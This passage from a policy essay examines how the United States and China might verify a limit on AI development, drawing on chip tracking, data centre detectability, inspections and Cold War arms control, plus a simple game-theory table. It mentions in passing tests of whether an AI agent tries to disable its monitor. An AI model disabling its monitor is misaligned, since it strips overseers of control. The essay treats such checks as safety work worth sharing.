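Sceptics in each country also suspect the other's motives for talking. Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. American sceptics can argue the reverse, that a country behind in the race would use talks to delay new restrictions or learn how the leader tests its models.

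In November, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The talks evidently did not delay these restrictions, and competition still overshadowed the summit. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that cooperation brought no relief from American pressure.

The risk of giving away information depends on what the two sides exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could get in the way. A method for checking whether an agent tries to disable its monitor is probably safe to share. A full set of questions for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen would be riskier, because it could show the recipient which abilities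 to look for.

### What each government could see

Under a limit on AI development, each side would want to know whether the other was complying. Chips are the easiest place to start checking, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones and sellers keep records of where they go. But counting the chips in a country doesn't show who is using them, because users abroad can rent them, a practice the United States restricts. Sales records will also cover less of China's computing power as it makes more of its own chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while it built up its own supply.

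Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 needs roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, so satellites can see its buildings, power lines and cooling systems. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial building. At the speed assumed earlier, the smaller site could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months.

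A training run is almost invisible from outside, because a data centre training a new model can use about as much power as one answering customers' questions. A developer can also split a run among several sites. Satellites cannot detect improvements in algorithms.

Inspectors inside the building could learn more, but each government would worry that they might also discover model weights, unpublished training methods, customers' data or military projects. They would also learn where the most valuable equipment was and how well guards protected it, which would help a government that later wanted to sabotage the site. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating can also make the inspected country less secure.

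Technical designs might reduce what inspectors need to see. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store digital fingerprints of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check the fingerprints on a sample of chips against it. In principle, inspectors could confirm the size of the run without taking away a copy of the model. But both governments would have to trust the chips' security, and each might suspect the other of tampering with them.

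### What arms control teaches

Negotiators have often limited what they could count instead of what they feared most. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union capped missile launchers because satellites could see silos and submarines but not the number of warheads inside a missile. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides put more of them on each missile. A limit on large data centres could similarly encourage developers to get more from each chip.

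Inspectors later entered sensitive sites to answer narrow questions. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out. The factory made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so inspectors could X-ray some containers to tell the two apart. The New START treaty of 2010 let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers concealed their design. AI inspectors might similarly check how much computing a run used without learning what the model could do.

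The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 illustrates how hard it is to enforce a ban on activities that are easy to hide. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running an enormous secret weapons programme. Laboratories that made weapons could look much like laboratories that made vaccines. A treaty against dangerous AI research would face the same difficulty, especially if small teams could do the work with ordinary computers.

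Checking compliance with a treaty can work even when a government cheats. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989. The radar never came into service, so the Americans had ample time to object and prepare.

### How checking reduces the loss from being deceived

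When the Senate considered the 1987 missile treaty, the American negotiator Paul Nitze offered a standard under which verification could miss some violations, as long as it revealed any militarily significant one early enough for the United States to respond and deny the cheater the benefit.

The assurance game shows why early detection matters. As before, joint restraint is worth 4 to each government, racing alone is worth 3, and a joint race is worth 2. Suppose that a government holding back always discovers a secret race eventually and then joins it, but loses 1 for every month it was deceived. If it is deceived for m months, its payoff from holding back alone is 2 − m, so holding back is the better choice only if it believes the probability that the other government will also hold back is greater than m/(1 + m).

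| Time before it discovers the race | Payoff from holding back alone | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.5 | 33% |
| One month | 1 | 50% |
| Two months | 0 | 67% |
| Three months | −1 | 75% |
| Six months | −4 | 86% |

Inspections that cut the delay from six months to one would lower the threshold from 86% to 50%, even if the rival's motives stayed the same. The government would need less trust because misplaced trust would do it less harm. The table keeps the payoff from racing alone at 3, though early discovery would reduce that too.

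AI leaves less time to resolve a suspected violation than the Krasnoyarsk radar did. A training run may last only a few months, and a model that helps build its successor could extend its owner's lead while inspectors are still arguing about their findings. Inspections every three months might come too late. Continuous monitoring of the largest data centres would suit this pace better, though it would also reveal more about the work done there.

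A government can shorten the time it needs to respond to cheating without its rival's help, for example by keeping spare chips and a trained team ready to resume work. That would make holding back safer. But a foreign observer could easily mistake these reserves for preparation to cheat, so the two sides would do better to agree in advance on how large they may be.
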